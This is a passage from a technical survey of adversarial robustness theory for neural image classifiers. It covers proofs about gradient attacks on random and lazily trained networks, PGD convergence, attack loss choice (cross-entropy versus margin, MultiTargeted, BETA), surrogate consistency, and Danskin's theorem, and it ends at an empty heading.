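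Over a distance $r$, the gradient changes by at most about $r/\sqrt d$. The network is therefore nearly linear until $r$ approaches $\sqrt d$, the length of the input, but a step of length about 1 is enough to change the sign of its output.

With 10,000 pixel values of size about 1, the image has length 100 and $H$ is about 0.01. A gradient step of length 1 (1% of the image's length) moves each pixel value by about 0.01 on average and changes the output by about 1, with a curvature error of about 0.005. A step of the same length in a random direction would change the output by only about 0.01.

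For ReLU networks, the output is roughly normal with variance 1/2 and the gradient has length close to $\sqrt{1/2}$, so the step length needed is distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. This length is below 0.67 for half of these networks and below 2 for about 95%.

These theorems use the $\ell_2$ norm, but the sign steps of $\ell_\infty$ attacks should work about as well here. A gradient with Gaussian entries has an $\ell_1$ norm of about $0.8\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. With 10,000 pixel values, moving each value by about 0.0125 in the right direction therefore changes the output as much as the $\ell_2$ step of length 1. This sign step has $\ell_2$ length 1.25, still far below 100.

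For smooth activations, the proof by Bubeck and colleagues allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. ReLU is harder because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which makes $H$ infinite. Their ReLU proof needs a width of at least order $d\log^2 d$ and below about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If we set the unspecified constants to one, then at $d=10{,}000$ the lower limit is about 850,000 and the upper limit about 9,000, so the theorem would cover no ReLU network with inputs of that dimension. The earlier numbers illustrate the mechanism, but the guarantee applies only at much larger $d$.

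### Deeper networks and other activations

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove the same kind of result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The narrowest layer only has to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, but the exponent in their proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so this theorem too applies only to very large networks. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with $d$ can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

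Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width, requiring only that it grow with $d$, and allow activations that aren't smooth. They work out how the outputs at the two ends of the gradient step vary together, so the network has to be nearly linear only along that line. This proves that the step finds a misclassification, but not that it comes close to the highest loss in the ball, because the function may curve upwards in other directions.

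Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step changes the sign of the output for at least 95% of random convolutional networks, provided the activation is smooth, the depth is constant and the layers don't widen too quickly. The step's length stays below a constant however large the image is.

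They first sketch the argument for a path of very small steps. With high probability, the output is at most $a$ in absolute value, the gradient at the image has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$ of the image. The gradient's length is then at least $2C/3$ along the path, so a path of length $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the output changes sign.

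Networks have random weights only at the start of training, but Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks. These had two to eight layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and separated even from odd MNIST digits. The images were scaled to length 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, so ordinary training had not moved this distance far from the scale in the theorem.

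### Networks close to their starting weights

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each hidden unit's weights stay close to their random starting values, a regime theorists call lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to two-layer ReLU networks of this kind. The images have length 1, and each hidden unit's weight vector starts with a length of about $\sqrt d$ and may move by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $C_0$ is a constant.

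For any given image, one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction of every network in this neighbourhood, with high probability over the starting weights. Because the theorem covers all these networks at once, it holds however the weights were trained, and adversarial training cannot produce a robust network without leaving the neighbourhood. Under attacks of radius about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, every network in the neighbourhood has an error rate of at least 90%.

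*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument, showing that a lazily trained network with large random initial weights keeps the fragility it had before training.

Wang and colleagues checked the theorem on MNIST zeros and ones. They trained networks against PGD and, after each update, projected the weights back into the allowed neighbourhood. With 1,000 hidden units and a limit of $10/\sqrt m$ on weight movement, accuracy under PGD fell to zero once the radius slightly exceeded $5/\sqrt d$, or about 0.18 for full-size images. They then fixed the radius at 0.2 and relaxed the limit on weight movement. Once the limit was just above $25/\sqrt m$, PGD found no adversarial examples against the trained networks.

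The theorem requires the width $m$ to lie between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. With constants of one, no width satisfies both bounds until $d$ reaches about 3 million, roughly the number of values in a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel colour photograph. The experiments used inputs of at most 784 pixels, so the pattern seems to hold well outside the range of the proof.

The gradient step is reliable inside the neighbourhood because every network there is fragile. Any robust networks lie outside it, where the proof doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues used PGD to measure the robustness they found outside the neighbourhood, so their perfect scores are only upper bounds on the true robustness.

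### Where PGD ends on a wide network

Flipping a prediction is not the same as reaching the highest loss. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, study where PGD ends up. Their network has two layers, random weights and the softplus activation $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth version of ReLU. PGD maximises the squared error over an $\ell_2$ ball from a random start. It multiplies the raw gradient by a step size $\eta$ and doesn't rescale the gradient first. The theorem needs

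- a width $m$ of at least order $d^{5/2}$;
- a radius $\epsilon$ below order $(\log m)^{-2}$;
- a step size $\eta$ below both $\epsilon^2$ and order $(\log m)^{-2}$.

With high probability, PGD then reaches a point on the sphere of radius $\epsilon$ within $O(\eta^{-2})$ steps, at a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ from a local maximum.

The proof has two stages. Inside the ball the gradient does not vanish, so each step raises the loss by an amount proportional to $\eta$ and the path must reach the sphere. On the sphere the only critical points are local maxima and minima, and a path from a random start stays away from the minima, so it keeps climbing until it is near a maximum.

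For MNIST, with all constants set to one, the theorem requires 17 million hidden units, a radius of at most 0.0036 and about 6 billion steps. Even then, $\sqrt\eta$ equals $\epsilon$ at the largest allowed step size, so the theorem guarantees only that the end point is within the ball's radius of a maximum. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem helps explain why PGD keeps making progress, but it can't explain why 7 or 40 steps would be enough.

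A local maximum can also be much lower than the global one, as in the two-pixel example. Deng and colleagues assume that the model's error stays away from zero throughout the ball. This rules out the kind of second maximum that squared loss produced on linear models.

They also show that for a small enough $\epsilon$ the sphere has only one local maximum, which is then the global one, but they give no explicit threshold. The condition $K<1$ suggests that the threshold is large. In such a network $\|g\|$ is about a constant and $H$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so $K$ should stay below 1 for any radius well below $\sqrt d$, which is far above the limit in the theorem. This assumes that the Hessian estimate by Bubeck and colleagues holds throughout the ball, which they argue only informally.

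### Penalising distance

Another approach is to change the inner problem until it becomes easy. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the limit on the size of the perturbation and make the attacker pay for distance. With a squared $\ell_2$ penalty, the attacker solves

$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \gamma\|\delta\|^2$$

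Let $H$ now be the fastest rate at which the input gradient of the loss changes anywhere. The second derivative of the loss is then at most $H$ in every direction, and the penalty subtracts $2\gamma$ from it. If $\gamma > H/2$, the result is negative in every direction, which makes the objective strongly concave. It has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to it quickly from any start. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition with $H$ in place of $H/2$, because their general version assumes a penalty with half as much curvature.)

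This guarantee limits how far the attacker can move. At the maximum, the penalty exactly balances the gradient, so $2\gamma\delta = \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. If $\gamma>H/2$, the length of $\delta$ is less than the length of that gradient divided by $H$. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at the point the attacker reaches. To let the attacker move by 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ radius on CIFAR-10, $H$ must be below 2. The user also cannot set a radius in advance, because how far each image moves depends on its own gradient.

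In the two-pixel example, any $\gamma$ above 7.5 leaves a single maximum. With $\gamma=10$, it lies at (0.071, 0.029), and gradient ascent reaches it even from the starting point where PGD got stuck. But the loss there is 0.638, below the 0.693 needed for a misclassification. With $\gamma=9$, the maximum moves to (0.106, 0.061), where the loss is 0.722 and the model misclassifies the input. However, this point is slightly outside the original box.

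The penalty also gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, which PGD cannot. For any $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, the penalty is at most $\gamma\epsilon^2$, so the loss at $x+\delta$ is at most the penalised maximum plus $\gamma\epsilon^2$. The two-pixel box fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.141. With $\gamma=9$, the bound for that ball is 0.588 + 0.180 = 0.768, and the true maximum over the box is 0.75. Sinha and colleagues average this inequality over many images to certify trained models.

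The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous. Sinha and colleagues instead trained an MNIST classifier with ELU, a smoother activation. The penalised problem was strongly concave on 98% of the training images, and the classifier kept at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Against small perturbations, it matched or beat models trained with other adversaries, including PGD, but it did worse against large perturbations.

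Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that the condition on $\gamma$ is unrealistic for neural networks. If $\gamma$ is large enough to guarantee concavity, the attack hardly changes the images, and training is close to ordinary training. The attacker is powerful only when $\gamma$ is far smaller than $H$, and gradient ascent is then only a local search again.

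They do offer a way to detect some of the search's failures. Suppose the search has found an end point for each of several images with the same label. If exchanging these end points among the images would reduce the total squared distance between images and end points, the search has missed the maximum for at least one image, because the exchange leaves the total loss unchanged and lowers the total penalty. Passing this check doesn't prove that the search succeeded. Their improved search alternates gradient ascent with such exchanges.

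*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves convergence for a related inner problem, but it assumes that an oracle supplies the maximiser at each step because gradient ascent may not find it.

### What adversarial training does to curvature

Random weights, weights that barely change and a heavy penalty all help keep the gradient from changing direction much over the distance the search covers. Adversarial training guarantees none of these conditions, and it could raise or lower the ratio $H\epsilon/\|g\|$.

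Adversarial training can lower the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises sharply inside the ball and PGD finds the high point, the next training update reduces the loss there, which tends to flatten the surface. Mehouachi and Jabari plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images and saw it become locally convex within ten epochs (passes through the data) of training against one-step adversaries. They use this to justify searching only the edge of the ball, since a convex function has a maximum there. But a convex function can still be strongly curved and have several local maxima, as squared loss did on linear models.

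Training also shrinks the denominator, $\|g\|$. If a network's gradient barely changes across the ball, the network can keep its answer there only if $\epsilon\|g\|$ is smaller than the size of its output. Suppose $\epsilon=0.5$ and $H=0.1$, and training reduces $\|g\|$ from 1 to 0.05. $K$ rises from 0.1 to 2, so PGD is no longer guaranteed a single maximum. This is harmless because no perturbation in the ball can change the output by more than 0.0375. With $H=10$ and the same small gradient, the bound is 1.275, and there may be an adversarial example that the gradient at the clean image barely indicates. A small gradient is therefore evidence of robustness only if the curvature is also small.

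Small gradients also slow the search. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proves that a PGD step of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by at most $\alpha\|g\|+H\alpha^2/2$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss at the current point. When Deng and colleagues adversarially trained a convolutional network on MNIST, PGD left low-loss points easily at the start of training and after a few epochs, but much more slowly after many epochs. Part of this slowdown may come from their use of raw gradients, which shrink as the model's error shrinks. Ordinary PGD avoids that part because it uses sign steps or normalised steps.

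The strength of the training adversary also matters, because training against one-step attacks can make the network abruptly lose its near-linearity. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and the newer theorem by Daniely and Mehalel still assumes random weights. Mianjy and Arora prove a convergence theorem for adversarial training, but they do so by changing the loss that PGD maximises.

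The curvature of a finished network is also hard to check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that computing even a network's maximum steepness is NP-hard, and that upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, reach about a million. They expect curvature to be at least as hard to bound. A low $H$ would justify trusting PGD on a particular model, but proving that $H$ is low may be as hard as proving the model robust.

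## Proofs about the loss being maximised

The proofs so far concern how high a loss PGD reaches, but with three or more classes, the point of highest cross-entropy may be correctly classified even when the ball contains an adversarial example. This is because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the predicted class also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

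### Losses that decide nothing

Suppose a model chooses among $K$ classes and gives the correct one probability $p$. If $p$ is above 1/2, no other class can match it and the answer is right. If $p$ is below $1/K$, at least one other class must have more than $1/K$, so the answer is wrong. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong.

Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. With $K$ classes, a loss below $\log 2$ always means the prediction is right, and a loss above $\log K$ always means it is wrong. Between these limits, the prediction could be either. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two limits. The undecided range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. With two classes, the limits coincide.

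Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the mismatch between loss and misclassification can get worse as the number of classes grows, because the loss at a correctly classified point can grow without limit while a misclassified point can still have a loss barely above 0.69.

Running the same search with two losses gives some idea of how much this matters on trained models. Le and colleagues attacked one network per dataset using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss, a rescaled margin. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack, where lower means a stronger attack.

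| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.4% | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33.6% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 29.4% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

Changing only the loss shifted the result by 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points. Three networks are too few to show that the gap grows with the number of classes, and some of the gap may arise because one loss is easier to maximise than the other.

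### A linear classifier with three classes

Robey and colleagues also work through an example in which finding the highest loss is easy. The image has two values, $x=(0,-1)$, and the classifier's three scores are

$$f(x) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The first class is correct, and the attacker may move the image anywhere within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.8. After a perturbation $\delta$ the scores are $(1-\delta_2,\, -\delta_1,\, \delta_1)$, which gives a cross-entropy of

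$$\log\!\big(1 + (e^{\delta_1}+e^{-\delta_1})\,e^{\delta_2-1}\big)$$

Increasing $\delta_2$ lowers the correct class's score. Moving $\delta_1$ in either direction raises one incorrect class's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it adds little to the loss. The attacker therefore maximises the loss by using the whole perturbation budget to increase $\delta_2$.

| Perturbation | Scores | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
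|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | right |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | right |
| (−0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, 0.57, −0.57) | 0.399 | 0.920 | wrong |

The point (−0.57, 0.57) maximises the second class's lead over the first, and it changes the label even though its cross-entropy is lower than the maximum in the ball. Adversarial examples exist here once the radius exceeds 0.71, but the point of highest cross-entropy is still classified correctly until the radius reaches 1. More steps and restarts would not change where the search ends, because the loss has only one maximum in the ball.

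With small steps and a uniformly random start, about four in five PGD runs still pass through a misclassified region before they reach (0, 0.8). The attack succeeds on those runs if it checks the label at every step, but fails if it returns only its last point. When PGD starts from the clean image, it goes straight to (0, 0.8) without passing through any misclassified point.

The gradient formulas in Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, help explain this. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy is

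$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y$$

A step along this gradient combines the directions that raise each rival class's score, weighted by that class's probability. In the three-class example, the two rivals start with equal probabilities and opposite gradients, so their terms cancel and only the term that lowers the correct class's score remains.

The effect can also be tiny. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) consider a classifier whose three scores are its three inputs, at the point (3, 2, 1). Adversarial examples exist there from an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.707, and the point of highest cross-entropy becomes adversarial at a radius of about 0.722. The third class has a low probability, so it diverts little of the perturbation budget.

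### One search per class

To remove the mismatch, the attacker can maximise the lead of each wrong class $j$ over the correct class:

$$M_j(\delta) = f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)$$

Robey and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the $\delta$ and $j$ that make this lead largest. If the largest lead is positive, $\delta$ is an adversarial example; otherwise the ball contains none (counting ties as correct). This holds for any classifier and nearly restates the definition of misclassification. It helps in practice because each $M_j$ has a usable gradient, so the attacker can run $K-1$ ordinary PGD searches and keep the best result.

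The proposition assumes that each search finds the exact maximum. Even with two classes, where there is only one $M_j$, maximising it for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Searching class by class corrects the objective, but each search can still stop at a local maximum of its $M_j$.

Running a separate search for each rival class removes the local maxima that come from combining classes. The usual margin loss takes the largest of the leads $M_j$ at each point, so its maximum is in the right place, but PGD can start by climbing the wrong lead. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one pixel and three linear scores. One rival overtakes the correct class if the pixel moves far enough left. The other gains as the pixel moves right but never catches up. If PGD starts in the right half of the interval, it climbs to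 the right-hand end and fails. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while two searches with one target each always succeed.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted, their class-by-class attack, finds the largest margin within $K-1$ searches if the scores are linear throughout the ball. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with one pixel and three classes. When an adversarial example existed, plain PGD with two runs found one 96.2% of the time, and 92.4% of the time when only one rival class could win. So PGD is guaranteed to succeed on linear classifiers only when there are two classes.

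An attacker could save compute by targeting only the runner-up class at the clean image, but Mianjy and Arora show that this can fail too. For example, suppose the scores are $(2x_1,\, x_1,\, 10x_2)$, the clean image is (1, 0), the first class is correct, and the $\ell_2$ radius is 0.3. The second class is the runner-up, but it cannot overtake the first within that radius. The third class has the lowest score at the clean image, but at (1, 0.3) it scores 3 and the first class scores 2.

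Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss in this example. At the clean image, its gradient is (−0.42, 0.90), which points mainly towards the third class, and one step of length 0.3 changes the predicted label. The gradient of the margin loss is (−1, 0), and following it leads to (0.7, 0), where the prediction is still correct.

Experiments on trained networks are similarly mixed. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two within one run lowered measured robust accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Xie and colleagues instead use the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability. This difference is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input, and its gradient still takes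 every class into account. In their tests on 29 of the most robust models listed by RobustBench, attacks using this loss beat the other single-loss attacks they tried.

MultiTargeted's advantage also depends on the network. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Gowal and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 44.05% with MultiTargeted and 44.51% with tuned plain PGD, using the same amount of compute. One run per class did better than hundreds of plain restarts. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, plain PGD was slightly stronger, with a robust accuracy of 88.21% against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST model being much less linear near its inputs, so that each lead has several local maxima and restarts are a better use of compute.

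The choice of attack can change whether one model looks more robust than another. Of two ImageNet networks, the one with extra layers meant to remove noise looked clearly more robust under plain PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### Training against the margin

Robey and colleagues turned their proposition into an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). For each wrong class, it searches for the point where that class has the largest lead over the correct class, then keeps the point with the largest lead overall. Their training method, BETA-AT, minimises cross-entropy at that point. The attacker and the trainer therefore use different losses, which is why the paper's title refers to a "non-zero-sum game".

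On nine CIFAR-10 models from the top of RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps and no restarts gave robust accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and it took about a fifth as long. But a targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. BETA's strength seems to come from searching class by class, which MultiTargeted already did, rather than from anything specific to BETA.

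More surprisingly, Robey and colleagues saw almost no robust overfitting with BETA-AT, meaning that robust test accuracy barely fell as adversarial training continued. They trained one small network with ordinary 10-step PGD and another with 10-step BETA. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the end of training, while the BETA-trained network's fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. Their best checkpoints were about equally accurate under Auto-PGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%. So BETA-AT mainly removed the need to stop training early, and with ten classes it takes about nine times as many attack steps as ordinary PGD training.

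Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting results from using the wrong loss for the attacker. If so, it should disappear in two-class problems, where the largest cross-entropy and the largest margin occur at the same point. They trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

### What cross-entropy still guarantees

Robey and colleagues claim that the usual surrogate loss "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers. That is too strong a claim about the classifier, though it is right about the attacker, since even a perfect maximiser of the surrogate can return a point that the classifier still labels correctly.

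Every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$. If the true inner maximum for an image is below 0.693, the ball therefore contains no adversarial example. Averaging over images gives

$$\text{share of images with an adversarial example} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average inner maximum}}{\log 2}$$

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves this inequality for two classes and a general family of losses, with the loss at a margin of zero in place of $\log 2$. For cross-entropy, the inequality also holds with more classes, because a misclassified image still has a loss of at least $\log 2$. If the inner maximum averages 0.07, at most about 10% of images have an adversarial example. The bound becomes useless once the average reaches $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. It also requires the true inner maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on that, so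 a training loss of 0.07 does not prove the 10% figure.

Cross-entropy cannot rank classifiers reliably, even with two classes. Suppose model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 at every point of every ball. It has no adversarial examples, and its worst-case loss is 0.691. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.499 on 98% of images and practically 1 on the rest. B is wrong on 98% of images, but its average worst-case loss is 0.681, so B is better under the min-max formula.

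Le and colleagues prove that reversals nearly this extreme exist at every positive radius, for the margin and DLR losses as well as for cross-entropy. Only a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant for each label, always ranks classifiers correctly. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and the error count ranked in opposite orders under attack. However, the part of their theorem about the error count applies equally to training without an attacker, where cross-entropy works well despite the same imperfection, so these reversals alone are weak evidence against adversarial training.

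A loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest value that any function can reach also drives the error rate to its lowest value. Cross-entropy is consistent in ordinary two-class training. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) shows that, with an attacker, no convex function of the margin is consistent for every data distribution.

The known counterexample is strange, though. The images of both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, so an image gives no information about its label. Always answering with one class gives a robust error of 50%, the best possible. Another model's output is slightly positive everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is slightly negative. Its worst-case cross-entropy is practically $\log 2$, the lowest possible here, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can move any image to a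 point where the output has either sign.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows when this kind of failure occurs. For data with a smooth enough distribution, cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. For two one-dimensional bell curves of equal width, this holds exactly when the radius is less than half the distance between their centres. If the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists, and by the inequality above, driving the true worst-case loss to zero also drives the robust error to zero.

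*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the $\rho$-margin loss is consistent for all distributions. This loss is 1 for a negative margin, falls steadily to 0 as the margin rises to $\rho$, and stays at 0 after that. But PGD can't climb it from a confidently correct image, because the gradient there is zero, as with the hinge loss.

### A convergence proof with a reflected loss

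Mianjy and Arora change the attacker's loss for a different reason. They consider two classes, where cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximiser, and want to prove that PGD converges. Let $z$ be the margin. Cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and their reflected loss is

$$-\log(1+e^{z})$$

Both losses rise as the margin falls, but their gradients differ in size. When the model is right with a margin of 10, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin is about 0.00005, while that of the reflected loss is almost 1. An attack that uses raw gradients therefore hardly moves with cross-entropy but moves much further with the reflected loss. Sign steps discard the size of the gradient, so they follow the same path with either loss.

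Their experiment on MNIST zeros and ones fits this. A raw-gradient attack within an $\ell_2$ radius of 2 gave an ordinarily trained network an error rate of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. The basic iterative method, which takes sign steps, gave 28.6% with either loss at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1.

The weak attack was still useful for training. A network trained against the raw-gradient attack with cross-entropy had an error rate of 3.4% under the reflected attack, compared with 25.6% after ordinary training. Training with the reflected loss reduced it to 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, where Mianjy and Arora targeted the most likely wrong class, training with and without reflection gave the same robust accuracy of about 49% with 16-step attacks of radius 8/255. Those runs lasted only 20 epochs, probably too few to show any effect on robust overfitting.

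The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(t)=\max(\alpha t,\,t)$$

The activation $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope $\alpha$ for negative ones. Each $a_r$ is fixed at $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$, and training changes only the hidden weights. A perturbation is $\beta$-effective if, with the hidden weights rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, it makes the margin $-\beta$ or lower, so the model misclassifies the perturbed input by at least $\beta$.

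Suppose the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains a $\beta$-effective perturbation $\delta^*$, where

$$\beta \ge 2\epsilon(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m$$

Let $q(\delta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. After $T$ steps of a small enough size $\eta$, PGD on the reflected loss returns a point $\delta_T$ with

$$q(\delta^*) \;\le\; 2\,q(\delta_T) + \frac{4\epsilon^2}{\eta T}$$

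With enough steps, PGD therefore finds a perturbation that gives the wrong class at least about half the probability that $\delta^*$ gives it. But $q(\delta^*)$ is always below 1, so the theorem never guarantees that $q(\delta_T)$ reaches one half, the threshold for misclassification.

The bound is still enough for training. If training makes $q$ small on average at the points PGD finds, $q$ must also be small on average at the $\beta$-effective ones. Every such point has $q$ of at least one half, so images with a $\beta$-effective perturbation must be rare. The full training theorem makes these assumptions about the data:

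- no image is longer than $R$;
- a linear classifier with weights of length 1 separates the classes with a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every image;
- $\gamma$ is larger than the attack radius $\epsilon$;
- each update uses a new image drawn from the same distribution.

Training then produces, at some point, a network for which the expected share of images with a $\beta$-effective perturbation is at most $2\tau$. With suitably scaled starting weights, the number of updates it needs is of order

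$$\left(\frac{R+\epsilon}{(\gamma-\epsilon)\,\alpha\,\tau}\right)^2$$

This result holds for any width and any bounded starting weights, so it also covers networks whose weights move far from their starting values. Unlike earlier convergence proofs for adversarial training, it doesn't assume that the training algorithm is given the best perturbation.

### The requirement on β

The requirement on $\beta$ weakens the result considerably. Mianjy and Arora do not draw this consequence, but it follows from a bound in their own proof. With the hidden weights rescaled, the input gradient is never longer than $\kappa\sqrt m$. The clean image is at most $\epsilon$ away from the $\beta$-effective point, so the margin there can be higher by at most $\epsilon\kappa\sqrt m$:

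$$y f(x) \;\le\; -\beta + \epsilon\kappa\sqrt m \;\le\; -(1-2\alpha)\,\epsilon\kappa\sqrt m$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the right-hand side is negative and the model misclassifies the clean image. For a slope of 0.01, a common choice, the model must also misclassify every point of the ball within $1.98\epsilon$ of $\delta^*$, which is nearly the whole ball.

So for slopes below 1/2, the training theorem limits only how often the model is badly wrong on clean images. A model that classifies every clean image correctly has no $\beta$-effective perturbations, so it satisfies the theorem's conclusion even if an attacker can fool it on every image.

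Mianjy and Arora show that $\beta$ can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking $\kappa$, but this multiplies every output by the same constant, so no prediction changes and the calculation above still holds. Their proof also treats any two points in the ball as at most $\epsilon$ apart, although they can be up to $2\epsilon$ apart. Correcting this doubles the required $\beta$, and the clean image is then already misclassified for every slope below 3/4.

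The theorem is more informative as the slope approaches 1, where the network becomes almost linear. At exactly 1, the requirement on $\beta$ disappears and the theorem gives a true robustness guarantee, but the classifier is then linear, so a single gradient step of length $\epsilon$ already finds its worst perturbation.

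## Proofs about the training step

Finding the exact worst perturbation does not guarantee that the next training update improves the worst case. A small enough update lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack returned. But it also changes the loss elsewhere in the ball, and another perturbation may then have a higher loss than the first one had before the update.

### Danskin's theorem

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the inner maximum for one image:

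$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training has to lower the average of $\phi$, but the worst perturbation can move whenever $\theta$ changes. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which we can ignore this movement when computing derivatives. The version that Mądry and colleagues use requires that

- the set of allowed perturbations is compact, as a norm ball is;
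- the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ for every perturbation;
- its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

Then $\phi$ has a derivative in every direction $h$, and it equals

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

where $\delta^*$ runs over all the perturbations that reach the highest loss. If there is only one, $\phi$ is differentiable, and its gradient is simply the parameter gradient at that perturbation. Training can then treat the perturbed image as an ordinary training image.

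Mądry and colleagues claimed a stronger corollary, that the negative parameter gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for $\phi$, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. Ties between maximisers would then be harmless. The claim has been influential, and summaries of the theorem, such as the one by Maini and colleagues, often leave out the uniqueness condition.

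*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes the corollary with a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss $\phi$ at every learning rate. The error in the original proof is the step from a positive derivative of $\phi$ along the gradient to the conclusion that $\phi$ must fall in the opposite direction. That step is valid for a differentiable function, but at a tie $\phi$ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

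Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the simplest counterexample in a *Mathematics of Data* lecture. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with one parameter $\theta$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta)=|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation is a maximiser. The parameter gradient at $\delta=1$ is 1, but a step in the opposite direction, −1, raises $|\theta|$. This disproves the corollary, though only at a point where $\phi$ is already at its minimum.

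### Two tied perturbations

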